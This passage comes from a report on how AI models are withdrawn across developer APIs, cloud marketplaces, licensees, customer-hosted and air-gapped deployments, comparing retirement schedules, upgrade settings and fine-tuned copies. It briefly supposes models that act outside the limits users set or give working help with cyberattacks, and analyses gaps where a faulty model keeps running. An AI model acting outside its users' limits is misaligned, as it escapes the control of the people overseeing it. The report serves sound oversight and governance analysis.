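# Withdrawing an AI model from cloud marketplaces, licensees and private deployments

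## How a model reaches its users and what withdrawing it means

Withdrawing an AI model means stopping it from answering the people and programs that use it. Developers do this routinely when a newer model replaces an old one. Unplanned withdrawals are harder. A company releases a model, customers build products on it, and some weeks later the company's engineers find that it behaves dangerously, for instance by giving working help with cyberattacks or acting outside the limits its users have set. The company wants to stop the model everywhere. It can do this itself on its own servers, but the same model may also be running in Amazon's or Google's data centres under those companies' control, inside another firm's products under licence, on a bank's own hardware, or on a military network with no outside connection.

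A large language model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Engineers call this inference, which means using the weights to compute an answer to a prompt. Most customers never hold the weights. Their software sends requests to an endpoint, the network address where a remote service receives them. The requests go through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for asking the service to do something. Each request names a model, and the request fails if whoever runs the endpoint has removed that model. On the API that the developer Anthropic runs for its Claude models, the customer's program then receives error 404, the code also used for missing web pages, according to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's page announcing upcoming model retirements.

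A developer might want to take away access to an endpoint or possession of the weights, and taking away the weights is far more difficult. Which it needs to take away depends on the channel (the route by which users reach the model) and the host (the organisation whose machines run it).

### From the developer's own servers to published weights

A developer has the most control over its own service. Anthropic runs the Claude API, holds the weights behind it, records usage by customer and by model, and can switch a model off without a partner's agreement.

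When a cloud company sells access to a model, the withdrawal dates depend on who operates the service. Anthropic counts three such outlets as its own platforms alongside the Claude API: Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business), the Anthropic-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry, the model catalogue on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On these developer-operated channels, Anthropic runs the service and sets the withdrawal dates, even though the customer signs in with a cloud account and pays the cloud company. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude are partner-operated channels, where the cloud company runs the service and publishes its own dates. Product names do little to show which kind of channel a customer is on, since someone who reports using "Claude on AWS" could be using either Claude Platform on AWS or Amazon Bedrock.

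Amazon and Anthropic divide the work differently on the two Amazon offerings. On the first, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Amazon checks the customer's identity and permissions and sends the bill, while Anthropic runs the inference, limits how fast customers may send requests, and processes the data. Requests pass through a gateway that attaches a token identifying the customer and forwards them to Anthropic. Amazon could presumably block access there, but Anthropic controls the model. On Bedrock, Amazon does all of this work, and Anthropic says the service runs entirely on infrastructure that AWS controls.

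On Microsoft Foundry, a model's host and operator can be different companies. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* offers customers a choice between a service on Azure's machines and one on Anthropic's, both operated by Anthropic. With the Azure option, prompts and answers stay on Azure, including any that Anthropic's safety systems flag for its staff to review. Usage records and safety scores go to Anthropic's own machines, so the company can still track how customers use a model it doesn't host. Only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure so far, and the Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic aims to offer the same models both ways over time, according to *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. The Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud also runs inference on the cloud company's machines, according to *Claude on Google Cloud*.

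When a partner operates the channel, the developer loses direct access. Amazon keeps a separate deployment account for each company whose models it offers on Bedrock, and those companies cannot get into the accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic would have to get Amazon to stop Claude there. Google likewise operates its managed version of Claude, sets the lifecycle dates and governs the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. This arrangement is common for other models too. Google Cloud sells models from OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Mistral through its own endpoints, and does not share customers' prompts or the models' responses with third parties.

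The developer also sees less of how its model is used. Anthropic requires human review of how customers use Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as a condition of offering them on Bedrock, but Amazon's staff do the reviewing. Under AWS's *Data retention* rules, Amazon may keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and read them, and Anthropic receives none of them. If a dangerous behaviour first appeared in Bedrock traffic, Amazon's reviewers would be better placed than Anthropic to notice it.

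Unlike a cloud partner, a licensee has its own rights in the model. The main example is Microsoft, whose licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April. Microsoft hosts the models in its own Azure environment, where they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates, and OpenAI cannot see the prompts. If OpenAI shut down its own API, that alone would not stop the copies on Azure.

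Customers with the strictest rules tend to use the channels where a developer can do least on its own. Anthropic directs organisations to Bedrock if they need FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5, which are US government security standards for cloud services, or if they need AWS to be the only company that processes their data. InfoQ (2026) quoted an engineer, Gregor Beuster, who expected Anthropic's role as operator on Azure to "ruffle some feathers" in German companies and thought OpenAI's models, which Microsoft runs itself, were much easier to get approved.

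A developer can keep a good deal of control over a copy on the customer's own machines, or almost none. Google offers its Gemini models on a server that the customer buys and keeps on its own premises. Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are sealed-off software environments whose memory the hardware protects. The server keeps proving to Google over the internet that these environments are intact, a procedure called remote attestation. If this exchange, called the heartbeat, stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes, Google Cloud says. The stated purpose is security, but Google should also be able to stop the model by withholding its half of the exchange.

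Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, instead has customers download a container image, a package holding the model and the software to run it. A customer needs a licence code to download the image but, according to Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments*, can then copy it anywhere and run it without network access. Cohere also advertises in *Private deployments*, as a privacy benefit, that it has "zero access" to the data its customers process. That lack of access makes it harder to find out where a faulty model is still in use.

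An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to any less trusted network. Google sells a version of its cloud for such networks. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, staff download the software elsewhere, carry it in on an external or thumb drive, and check that the files arrived intact. An order to stop a model would have to reach people inside by a similar route or by telephone, and they would have to stop it themselves. Finally, anyone can download published weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, warns that a developer cannot recall them after release.

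Across these channels the power to stop the model passes from the developer to the cloud company or licensee, then to the customer, and in the end to anyone with a copy:

| Channel | Who holds the weights | Who runs the machines | Who can stop the model | Can the developer see usage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service (Claude API) | Developer | Developer, on its own or rented hardware | Developer | Yes |
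| Developer-operated service sold through a cloud (Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic-managed Claude on Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry) | Developer, sometimes on the cloud company's hardware | Cloud company or developer | Developer; the cloud company can also cut off access | Yes |
| Partner-operated cloud service (Amazon Bedrock, Google-managed Claude) | Cloud company has a working copy | Cloud company | Cloud company | Not the prompts or answers |
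| Licensee's product (OpenAI models on Azure) | Licensee has a working copy | Licensee | Licensee | Not the prompts or answers |
| Customer's machines, connected (Gemini on a Google-certified server) | Copy on the customer's server, inside protected software | Customer owns the hardware; developer manages the software | Customer, or developer through the heartbeat | Only that the server is running; data stays on site |
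| Customer's machines, unconnected copy (Cohere's container) | Customer | Customer | Customer | No |
| Air-gapped network | Operator of the network | Operator of the network | Operator of the network | No |
| Published weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | Anyone | Each holder, for its own copy only | No |

Traffic can also move between these rows. Anthropic tells customers they can run the same work on more than one platform and "fail over" between them, so that their software switches to a second channel when the first stops responding. This protects customers against outages, but it also means that a developer who closes only the channels it operates may push some use of a dangerous model onto Bedrock, where the developer can see less and has to ask someone else to act.

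### Retirement, suspension and recall

Withdrawal is any act that makes a model unavailable through a channel, whether planned or sudden, temporary or final. Retirement is withdrawal that is planned, announced and final. For example, Anthropic gave notice on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, recommended a replacement, and retired the model on 30 November. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on the Claude API about upcoming retirements, but it warns users of every cloud platform, including those it operates, to look up the retirement dates for their platform rather than rely on an email.

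A model can still exist, and even stay in use, after it is retired. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again one day. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Amazon removes a model from every AWS region when it reaches the end of its life on Bedrock, but a customer may still have access through a private arrangement with the provider.

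On these status pages, Anthropic calls a model "deprecated" when it has scheduled the model's retirement, but a deprecated model still works. Anthropic uses "legacy" for a model that gets no more updates and might be deprecated later, while AWS uses it for a model that already has an end date. The legacy period on Bedrock is the notice customers get between the announcement and that date. A company that uses Claude through both Anthropic and AWS could easily misread "legacy" on one of the two dashboards.

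A suspension takes effect suddenly, and the developer may later lift it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 became unavailable on every public channel in June 2026, and Anthropic now lists both as active.

Recall means removing or disabling copies that others already hold. If Cohere found a fault in a model and got a bank to delete the container from its servers, that would be a recall. Closing Cohere's own endpoint or cancelling the licence code would not affect the bank's copy, since the bank no longer needs the code to run what it has downloaded. Cohere would have to know which machines held copies, or trust the bank to know.

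### Right, means and speed

Withdrawing a model raises three questions: whether the developer has the right to stop it, whether it has the means, and how soon the stop takes effect. The answers can differ even on a developer's own API, where the questions are easy to confuse because the same company makes the decision and carries it out. Anthropic could technically remove a model from the Claude API at any moment, but it has told customers that they will get at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Virtualization Review (2026) reported that Anthropic has a further obligation on Foundry as the provider of the service-level agreement (SLA). An SLA sets out the standard of service a customer can expect, typically including how much of the time the service will be available. How far a safety emergency releases a developer from such promises depends on the contract.

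In other cases, one company may have the right to withdraw a model while another has the means. AWS generally applies its own dates to models on Bedrock, but for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol it follows OpenAI's lifecycle terms, including their exceptions for safety or compliance. OpenAI's terms therefore determine when the model may be withdrawn, but AWS has to remove it. When a model runs in a container on a customer's server, the developer may have a clear contractual right to end the use but no technical way to enforce it. With a mechanism like Google's heartbeat, a developer can shut the model off but might not be entitled to do so against a customer who has paid and broken no rule.

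The speed of a withdrawal is the time from the decision to the last answer the model gives through that channel. The Gemini server on a customer's premises should stop answering a little over half an hour after the heartbeat stops. A planned retirement on Bedrock gives customers six months or 45 days, depending on the model, to move their work, which is little indication of how fast Amazon could act in an emergency. On an air-gapped network, the model keeps running until somebody inside receives the message and acts on it. The developer cannot see usage there, so it has to rely on the operator to confirm that the model has stopped.

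## Who sets the retirement date on each cloud

A developer shares the decision about when to retire a model, or has no part in it, on platforms it doesn't operate. On Amazon Bedrock, the developer decides when a model's notice period begins, but Amazon sets how long it must last. On Azure, Microsoft sets a retirement date for each generally available OpenAI model at launch. As a result, a model often remains available on a cloud for months after its developer has switched it off on its own service, and sometimes the cloud company retires it first.

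### The published rules

Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It also gives each active model a tentative earliest retirement date, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice on its own API for generally available models, meaning those that have left preview. Image models and specialised variants, such as those for coding, get at least three months, and previews may get only two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

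Microsoft, which plans furthest ahead, normally closes a generally available model on Azure to new customers 12 months after launch and retires it after 18, though some developers set a shorter life for their models, such as 12 months. It counts each Azure subscription as a separate customer, so a company that already uses the model can't start using it from a new subscription. At least 60 days before retirement, Microsoft emails the owners of subscriptions where the model is still deployed. It grants no extensions, and after the retirement date every request returns error 410, "Gone".

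AWS changed its Bedrock retirement rules on 7 September 2026. Models launched before that day stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months and get a legacy period of at least six months, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, though customers may pay more in the later part of the legacy period. For newer models, AWS generally publishes the earliest possible end date. Most of these models get a six-month legacy period, and the rest get 45 days. If Anthropic and AWS gave notice on the same day, a model with the 45-day period could leave Bedrock before Anthropic's 60-day notice period ended. Under both sets of rules, AWS turns away new customers once the legacy period begins, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days.

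Google both develops Gemini and hosts it on Google Cloud, so it sets those dates alone. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* refers customers to the company's terms of service for the minimum notice before a shutdown, and the policy covers only the products listed in those terms. The only example given is a programming library, which Google kept for 12 months after announcing its end. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, Google also lists 16 October 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for at least one model.

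For models from other developers, Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists dates but no general minimum notice period. Seven of the eight models listed got about six months' notice, while Claude 3 Opus got 32 days.

| Service | Minimum time on the service | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-operated channels | Tentative earliest date for each active model | 60 days |
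| OpenAI's API | No general minimum | 6 months; 3 months for specialised and image models; possibly 2 weeks for previews |
| Azure, generally available models | 18 months, or less if the developer sets a shorter life | 60 days, with the date known from launch |
| Bedrock, launched before 7 September 2026 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Bedrock, launched since 7 September 2026 | Earliest end date for each model, where one applies | 6 months or 45 days |
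| Google Cloud, Google's own services | As the terms of service provide | As the terms of service provide |
| Google Cloud, partner models | No general minimum listed | No general minimum listed; usually about 6 months in practice |

### Claude 3 Haiku, channel by channel

Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude 3 Haiku, a small, fast model from March 2024, on 19 February 2026 and switched it off 60 days later. Google Cloud began its notice period four days after Anthropic's announcement, and AWS began 19 days after it. Both gave customers about six months, and these longer notice periods account for most of the delay between Anthropic's shutdown and theirs.

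| Channel | Notice began | Shutdown date | Days after Anthropic's retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 0 |
| Google Cloud | 23 February 2026 | 23 August 2026 | 125 |
| Bedrock, 11 regions, including two for US government use | 10 March 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 143 |
| Bedrock in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore | 10 October 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 207 |
| Bedrock in Zurich and São Paulo | 13 October 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 207 |
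| Bedrock in Canada (Central) | 15 October 2026 | 27 November 2026 | 221 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not listed | Not listed | – |

Customers in the last three Bedrock rows got a legacy period of 31 to 43 days, although AWS's published minimum for models of this age is six months. They may have expected this, because AWS had already retired the model in the larger regions and warns that a model may not stay indefinitely in a region that an end-of-life announcement leaves out. Older models lasted even longer in those regions. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on its own API on 21 July 2025, and AWS scheduled the model's retirement in Canada for 27 November 2026, 16 months later.

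As of June 2026, Microsoft's published Foundry schedule did not include Claude 3 Haiku. The oldest Claude model on it was Claude Opus 4.1, with a retirement date of 19 October 2026. But Anthropic says its own dates apply on Foundry, which would make the date 5 August. A customer who planned from Microsoft's schedule could have lost the model 75 days earlier than expected. On Bedrock, Opus 4.1 runs until 8 January 2027.

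A cloud company can also stop offering a model before its developer does. On 30 June 2025, Anthropic and Google Cloud both announced that they would retire Claude 3 Opus. Google set its shutdown for 1 August, while Anthropic kept the model on its own API until 5 January 2026.

### OpenAI's models on Azure

The dates for OpenAI's models on Azure also fall on both sides of the developer's own:

| Model | OpenAI's API | Azure, as of June 2026 | Later date |
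|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 | OpenAI, by 105 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 | OpenAI, by 92 days |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027 | Azure, by 57 days |

Microsoft's retirement dates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are 18 months after their releases, as its policy provides. OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5. It gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half of what it promises for generally available models, and its list of deprecations doesn't explain why. It published that notice on 14 October 2026, the day Microsoft had planned to retire GPT-4.1.

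Microsoft may have moved some of these dates since June. *Model deprecation dates*, a list for customers of the AI voice agent company Synthflow, gave 14 April 2027 for GPT-4.1 as of its last update in October. Its dates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were also about six months later than Azure's June dates, while its date for GPT-5.1 was the same. If Synthflow took its dates from Azure, Microsoft has extended GPT-4.1 and will now retire it three months after OpenAI does. GPT-4o was no longer on the list, which is consistent with a retirement date of 1 October.

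Customers have trouble finding out even a model's current retirement date. On Microsoft's support forum, Lu (2026) asked which date for GPT-5 was right, because the documentation and the Azure portal listed different ones. A moderator replied that the portal normally has the most up-to-date one. Software that checks a model's status automatically can also get it wrong, because Microsoft uses "Deprecated" in two senses. In the documentation, it means that a model still works for existing customers, but in the data that customers' programs read, it means that the model has stopped working.

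Dates can also differ within a single company. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but did not change the API at the time, so developers could keep using both models there for another 11 months. Microsoft's government cloud has its own schedule, which lists GPT-4.1 until October 2027.

Smaller hosts and resellers also set their own dates. Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, follows OpenAI's date for GPT-5 but set 9 October 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4, almost four months after Anthropic retired it. The German IT company T-Systems set an earlier date than Anthropic for Claude Fable 5. Its *Scheduled for Retirement* lists 30 November 2026, while Anthropic plans to keep the model until at least June 2027.

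### Why the dates differ

Companies retire old models mainly because the models take up hardware. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases. OpenAI told customers it wanted to "improve reliability and simplify model selection", in an email that a user reposted on its community forum as *Deprecation notice*. None of these reasons makes it urgent for another company to stop offering the model at the same time. If Anthropic is short of hardware, for example, Amazon isn't obliged to free any of its own machines.

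Capacity also varies by region. Microsoft first offers a new model through a global service, which can send requests to any of many data centres. It adds the model to single-region services last, as older models retire and free up machines. For example, eight regions had no regional service for GPT-5.1 until Microsoft retired two older versions of GPT-4o from that service on 31 March 2026 and put GPT-5.1 in their place. Yet in June, Microsoft still listed 1 October as the retirement date for those two versions, presumably for the other types of service, so a single date per cloud may not cover every shutdown.

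Each cloud company has also made promises to its own customers. Many of them chose Bedrock or Azure because they already bought their other services there, and they plan around Amazon's or Microsoft's dates. AWS has promised at least six months' notice, so it would break that promise if it followed Anthropic's 60 days. Microsoft also needs time to prepare a substitute. It waits until 90 to 120 days before a model retires to name the official replacement, in case a better one appears, and then gives customers on its global service about 90 days to test it.

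A longer life for a model can be a selling point for a cloud company. In February 2026, Microsoft told existing customers in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) that they could go on training their own versions of the two models "only on Microsoft Foundry". A cloud company that competes this way has a commercial reason to keep a model after its developer would rather drop it.

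### GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock

AWS applies its usual terms to OpenAI's models except GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's lifecycle terms and has no minimum availability date set by AWS. GPT-6 Astra arrived on Bedrock on 8 September 2026 and will stay until at least 8 September 2027, with a legacy period of at least six months, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. AWS's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists similar terms, with 13 July 2027 as the earliest end date.

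In an ordinary retirement, customers might not notice much difference between OpenAI and AWS. If GPT-6.1 Sol counts as a generally available model, OpenAI owes them six months' notice, the same notice most models get on Bedrock. But OpenAI could give that notice at any time, whereas AWS has promised to keep GPT-6 Astra for a year. This difference matters to companies now leaving GPT-5 and o3, since OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for both.

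The safety exception in OpenAI's terms is the larger change. If OpenAI found a serious fault in GPT-6.1 Sol and shortened the notice period on its own API, the same terms would allow AWS to retire the model sooner on Bedrock, and AWS's lifecycle policy would not require a six-month wait. AWS's published lifecycle rules have no such exception for other models, so a developer that wanted its model withdrawn early would have to rely on its contract with AWS or on AWS's willingness to act.

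### A later date when the model is unsafe

A gap of four or five months does little harm when a developer retires a model to free up hardware, because customers get more time to test a replacement and the old model is no more dangerous than before. But if the developer retires the model because of a safety fault, the gap leaves the faulty model in use on another company's cloud.

Suppose Anthropic found that a model gave working help with cyberattacks, announced its retirement and left the normal schedules in force. The model would run for another 60 days on the Claude API and for six months on Bedrock, assuming it had the usual legacy period there. New Bedrock customers could not start using it, but an attacker who already had access could keep it by sending a request at least once every two weeks. If Anthropic publicly gave its reason for the retirement, attackers would learn which model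 to look for while Amazon was still running it.

Nobody would have to follow the normal schedule in an emergency. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on shortened notice when it finds a security or compliance problem, and the Bedrock dates come from rules about planned retirements. A later date therefore shows only how long a partner will keep a model running if nobody intervenes.

A fault is harder to handle if it comes to light after the developer has retired the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the Claude API on 30 November 2026, but AWS will run it in 31 regions until 8 April 2027. If researchers discovered a dangerous behaviour in it this winter, Anthropic would have no public service of its own to switch off, and no current traffic on its own API in which to spot the problem or measure how common it was.

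Some customers may be able to keep using a model after the last published retirement date. AWS allows for private arrangements, and OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for this purpose. A developer that retired a model for safety reasons would have to find those customers and end their access separately.

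## Pinned versions, automatic upgrades and fine-tuned copies

After a host switches off a model, customers' software keeps sending requests for it. Those requests either fail or go to a different model, depending on how the software names the model and which upgrade setting the customer chose. Copies that customers have fine-tuned may keep running.

### What the software asks for

A pinned version is a dated release, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on OpenAI's API, that stays the same until the host removes it. Requests for it then fail.

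A moving alias is an undated name, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, that the developer can point at a newer version. If a version is faulty, the developer can redirect the alias to a repaired one, and everyone who uses the alias gets the repair without changing any code. Customers who pinned the faulty version keep it. The developer can also shut down an alias. *Deprecation notice* gave 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5-chat-latest. When GPT-5 retires, OpenAI will shut down the name gpt-5 together with the dated version behind it, and customers will have to put the new model's name into their code.

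On Azure, the customer creates a deployment, names it, and assigns it a model and version. The customer's software calls the deployment by name, so Microsoft can change the model behind it without any change to the code. *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) uses "prod-gpt4o" as an example deployment name in its sample code. After an automatic upgrade, a deployment with that name could be running GPT-5.1. A company trying to find out which of its products used a faulty model would have to look up the version behind each deployment.

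### Azure's three upgrade settings

Azure sells most models either by use, through what it calls standard deployments, or as reserved capacity. Each standard deployment of an OpenAI model has one of three upgrade settings:

| Setting | When Microsoft names a new default version | When the current version retires |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade when a new default is set | Moves to it within two weeks | Moves to the default, if it hasn't already |
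| Upgrade only at retirement | Stays on the current version | Moves to the default |
| Never upgrade | Stays on the current version | Stops working and returns error 410 |

If the customer has never chosen an upgrade setting, Azure upgrades the deployment when its model is retired, according to Microsoft's *Working with models*. Customers who do nothing will therefore normally get a substitute model rather than an outage.

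To stop everyone from using a faulty version, Microsoft would have to retire it. Naming a new default would move only deployments with the first setting, and Microsoft lets customers switch back to the previous major version until that version retires. Microsoft also gives at least two weeks' notice before changing the default.

Customers on preview models have less choice because they can't opt to stay on their current version. Microsoft either moves them to a newer version or shuts the model down, normally with at least 30 days' notice.

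### Reserved capacity and Bedrock

Microsoft doesn't automatically upgrade provisioned deployments, for which a customer reserves a fixed amount of processing capacity. It says it wants to give these customers the most control over when and how they change models. Automatic upgrades would also be difficult in practice, because the customer needs enough quota for the new model and Microsoft needs enough free machines to run it. On standard deployments, Microsoft transfers the quota itself.

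A customer with a provisioned deployment can ask Azure to replace the model in place, which takes 20 to 30 minutes without downtime. The customer can instead create a second deployment, move traffic to it gradually, and delete the first. This allows time to compare the two models but requires enough quota to run both at once. If the customer does neither before the retirement date, its requests fail.

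The upgrade setting can be misleading for provisioned deployments. In Microsoft's example of one, the returned data includes the value for "upgrade at retirement", even though Azure performs no such upgrade for this type. An administrator who checked only that field might expect Azure to substitute another model, and then face an outage when the old one is retired.

AWS tells Bedrock customers that migration to a new model "will not happen automatically" and that requests will fail after the old model's end-of-life date, apart from any private arrangements. Customers have to put the new model's identifier into their own code. For models launched before September 2026, the end date can vary by region, as it did for Claude 3 Haiku, so the same request might work in Canada and fail in Virginia. AWS advises customers to check a model's status in the region they use.

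### How GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4o

In January 2026, Microsoft warned customers that it would retire the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 31 March. *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API* (Mamidgi, 2026) includes a copy of the notice. Microsoft planned to name GPT-5.1 as the replacement on 9 March and upgrade deployments over the following weeks, unless the customer had opted out. Microsoft did not distinguish between the two automatic upgrade settings in the notice, so a customer who had chosen to upgrade "at retirement" may have got the new model up to three weeks early.

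The change applied only to standard deployments tied to a single region. Microsoft had postponed retirement to 1 October for all other deployment types, including reserved capacity.

The eight regions that got GPT-5.1 this way, seven in the United States and one in Sweden, had not offered it on single-region deployments before. Customers there could try it beforehand on Azure's global service, but a company that had to keep its data in one region might not have been able to test it with real data. Customers elsewhere had trouble planning. After finding no clear answer, Fernando (2026), in *Azure OpenAI Australia East Standard*, asked Microsoft in April whether GPT-4o would have any successor on standard deployments in that region.

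The new model also broke some customers' software. In late March, Nijenhuis (2026) reported that about 20% of a product's requests to "gpt-4o" had begun to fail at two in the morning, although nobody had changed the product. The requests included max_tokens, a setting that limits the length of an answer. GPT-4o accepts it, but GPT-5.1 requires a differently named setting. Nijenhuis was reluctant to rename it in case this broke the 80% that still worked. A Microsoft moderator pointed to automatic upgrades, and the 20% failure rate would fit a gradual switch that had so far moved a fifth of the traffic to the new model.

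A replacement model can cause problems without producing an error message like the one Nijenhuis got. It can write longer summaries, leave out fields that other software expects, or use its tools in a different order while the error rate stays flat, according to The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's guidance. Users may notice these changes before the company's monitoring detects them.

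### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples, such as past insurance claims and the right decision on each. It either alters the base model's weights or adds a small set of new weights that work only alongside them. Either way, the fine-tuned copy contains most of what the base model learned, and the host has to keep the base weights, altered or original, running while it serves the copy.

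Microsoft used to retire fine-tuned copies on the same dates as their base models, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*. It changed this in May 2025 because not all customers had time to retrain and test their models before GPT-4o retired (davevoutila, 2025, *What's new in Azure AI Foundry Fine Tuning*). Microsoft allowed fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to run for another 12 months at no extra charge. During that time, customers could also deploy them in new regions and at a larger scale.

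Microsoft has since extended these dates. Under the January 2026 notice, fine-tuning of the two older GPT-4o versions was to end on 31 March, but in February Microsoft let existing customers continue fine-tuning the August 2024 version. davevoutila wrote that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) through fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which were then due to stop working on 31 March 2027. By May, Microsoft had moved that date to 1 October 2027 and promised that existing customers could keep training new copies until at least 1 April, six months after the GPT-4o base model's scheduled retirement on Azure. In June, Microsoft also listed retirement dates for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini one year after those of the base versions.

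OpenAI allows no such gap on its own API, where fine-tuned copies shut down with their base model. As a result, the final date for GPT-4o depends heavily on where and in what form a customer uses it:

| Where GPT-4o runs | Scheduled or actual end |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| Azure, single-region standard deployments of the two older versions | 31 March 2026 |
| Azure, all other base deployments | 1 October 2026 |
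| OpenAI's API, base and fine-tuned | 14 January 2027 |
| Azure, fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 version | 1 October 2027 |

OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and in July it stopped accepting those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to train new copies, though they can use existing ones until OpenAI shuts down the base model.

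Bedrock stops new fine-tuning earlier in a model's life, when the legacy period begins. From then on, customers also can't reserve new capacity, but they can keep running copies they have already fine-tuned and set up new pay-per-use deployments of them. AWS urges customers to move these deployments to an active model before the base model's end-of-life date, which suggests that the copies stop working then too.

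### A fault in the base model

Suppose researchers found that a widely used base model gave working help with cyberattacks, while several hosts were serving thousands of fine-tuned copies of it. If each host applied its ordinary retirement rules to the base model at once, without any notice period, some copies would stop and others would not:

| What the customer is running | After the base model retires |
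|---|---|
| Azure standard deployment, either automatic setting or none chosen | Switches to another model |
| Azure standard deployment, never upgrade | Stops with an error |
| Azure reserved capacity | Stops with an error, unless the customer has already moved |
| Azure fine-tuned copy with a separate end date | Keeps running |
| OpenAI's API, pinned version or alias | Stops |
| OpenAI's API, fine-tuned copy | Stops |
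| Bedrock, base model | Stops with an error |
| Bedrock, fine-tuned copy | Probably stops |

The fine-tuned copies on Azure are the main gap. None of the three upgrade settings would close it, because they control only deployments of the base model. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency, but its lifecycle policy does not specify whether this would include fine-tuned copies. Microsoft would have to include them explicitly, because an order worded like the January notice for GPT-4o, which affected only base deployments, would leave them running.

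Microsoft should be able to find the fine-tuned copies, since it sets their retirement dates according to their base model. AWS might find this harder, because Bedrock customers have been able to use one customised model as the starting point for another since October 2025, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. A faulty base model could therefore have copies of copies, and AWS would need a record of each step to find them all.

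Deciding what to do with the fine-tuned copies would be much harder. Fine-tuning might have removed the fault from some and made it worse in others, and nobody would know which without testing them. Microsoft could not simply substitute a newer model, because customers would have to repeat the fine-tuning and check the results. Microsoft extended the life of these copies because customers needed more time for that work. If it stopped all the copies at once, hundreds of companies might lose a product with no replacement ready, but if it left them running during testing, attackers could keep using the ones that were still dangerous.

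### Whether to return an error or a substitute

Returning an error and substituting another model both take the faulty model out of use in ordinary deployments, but returning an error is faster to arrange. To substitute a model, Microsoft has to choose one and find machines for it in every region. It normally chooses a replacement only in the last few months before a planned retirement, and in June 2026 its schedule listed none for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Microsoft allowed about three weeks for the GPT-4o upgrade, even with the replacement chosen in advance.

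Substituting another model keeps the customer's product running, which may matter a great deal if the product answers emergency calls or checks prescriptions. But the customer may not have tested the new model for that work and might not notice the switch. A customer who doesn't know the old model was faulty has no reason to check what it produced. Returning an error gets the customer's attention, though they may respond by sending the same requests to another cloud that still offers the faulty model.

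Nagvekar recommends manual upgrades for high-risk and regulated products, upgrades at retirement for other important ones, and upgrades to each new default for low-risk ones. This protects the most sensitive products from untested changes, but they are also the ones that stop working if Microsoft retires a model suddenly. Nagvekar therefore advises every team to keep a tested fallback deployment. Some products switched to another model when Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable in June 2026. A fallback must run a different model to help with a fault in the base model, because a fine-tuned copy or the same model on a second cloud would probably have the same fault.

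## Paid support after end of life, from Windows to AI models

Software companies have long sold extended support to customers who can't stop using a product by the date its maker has set. Microsoft has done this for Windows XP, Windows 7 and Windows 10. AI companies now make similar offers for old models, but what their customers get is quite different from what Windows customers get.

### How Microsoft ends a version of Windows

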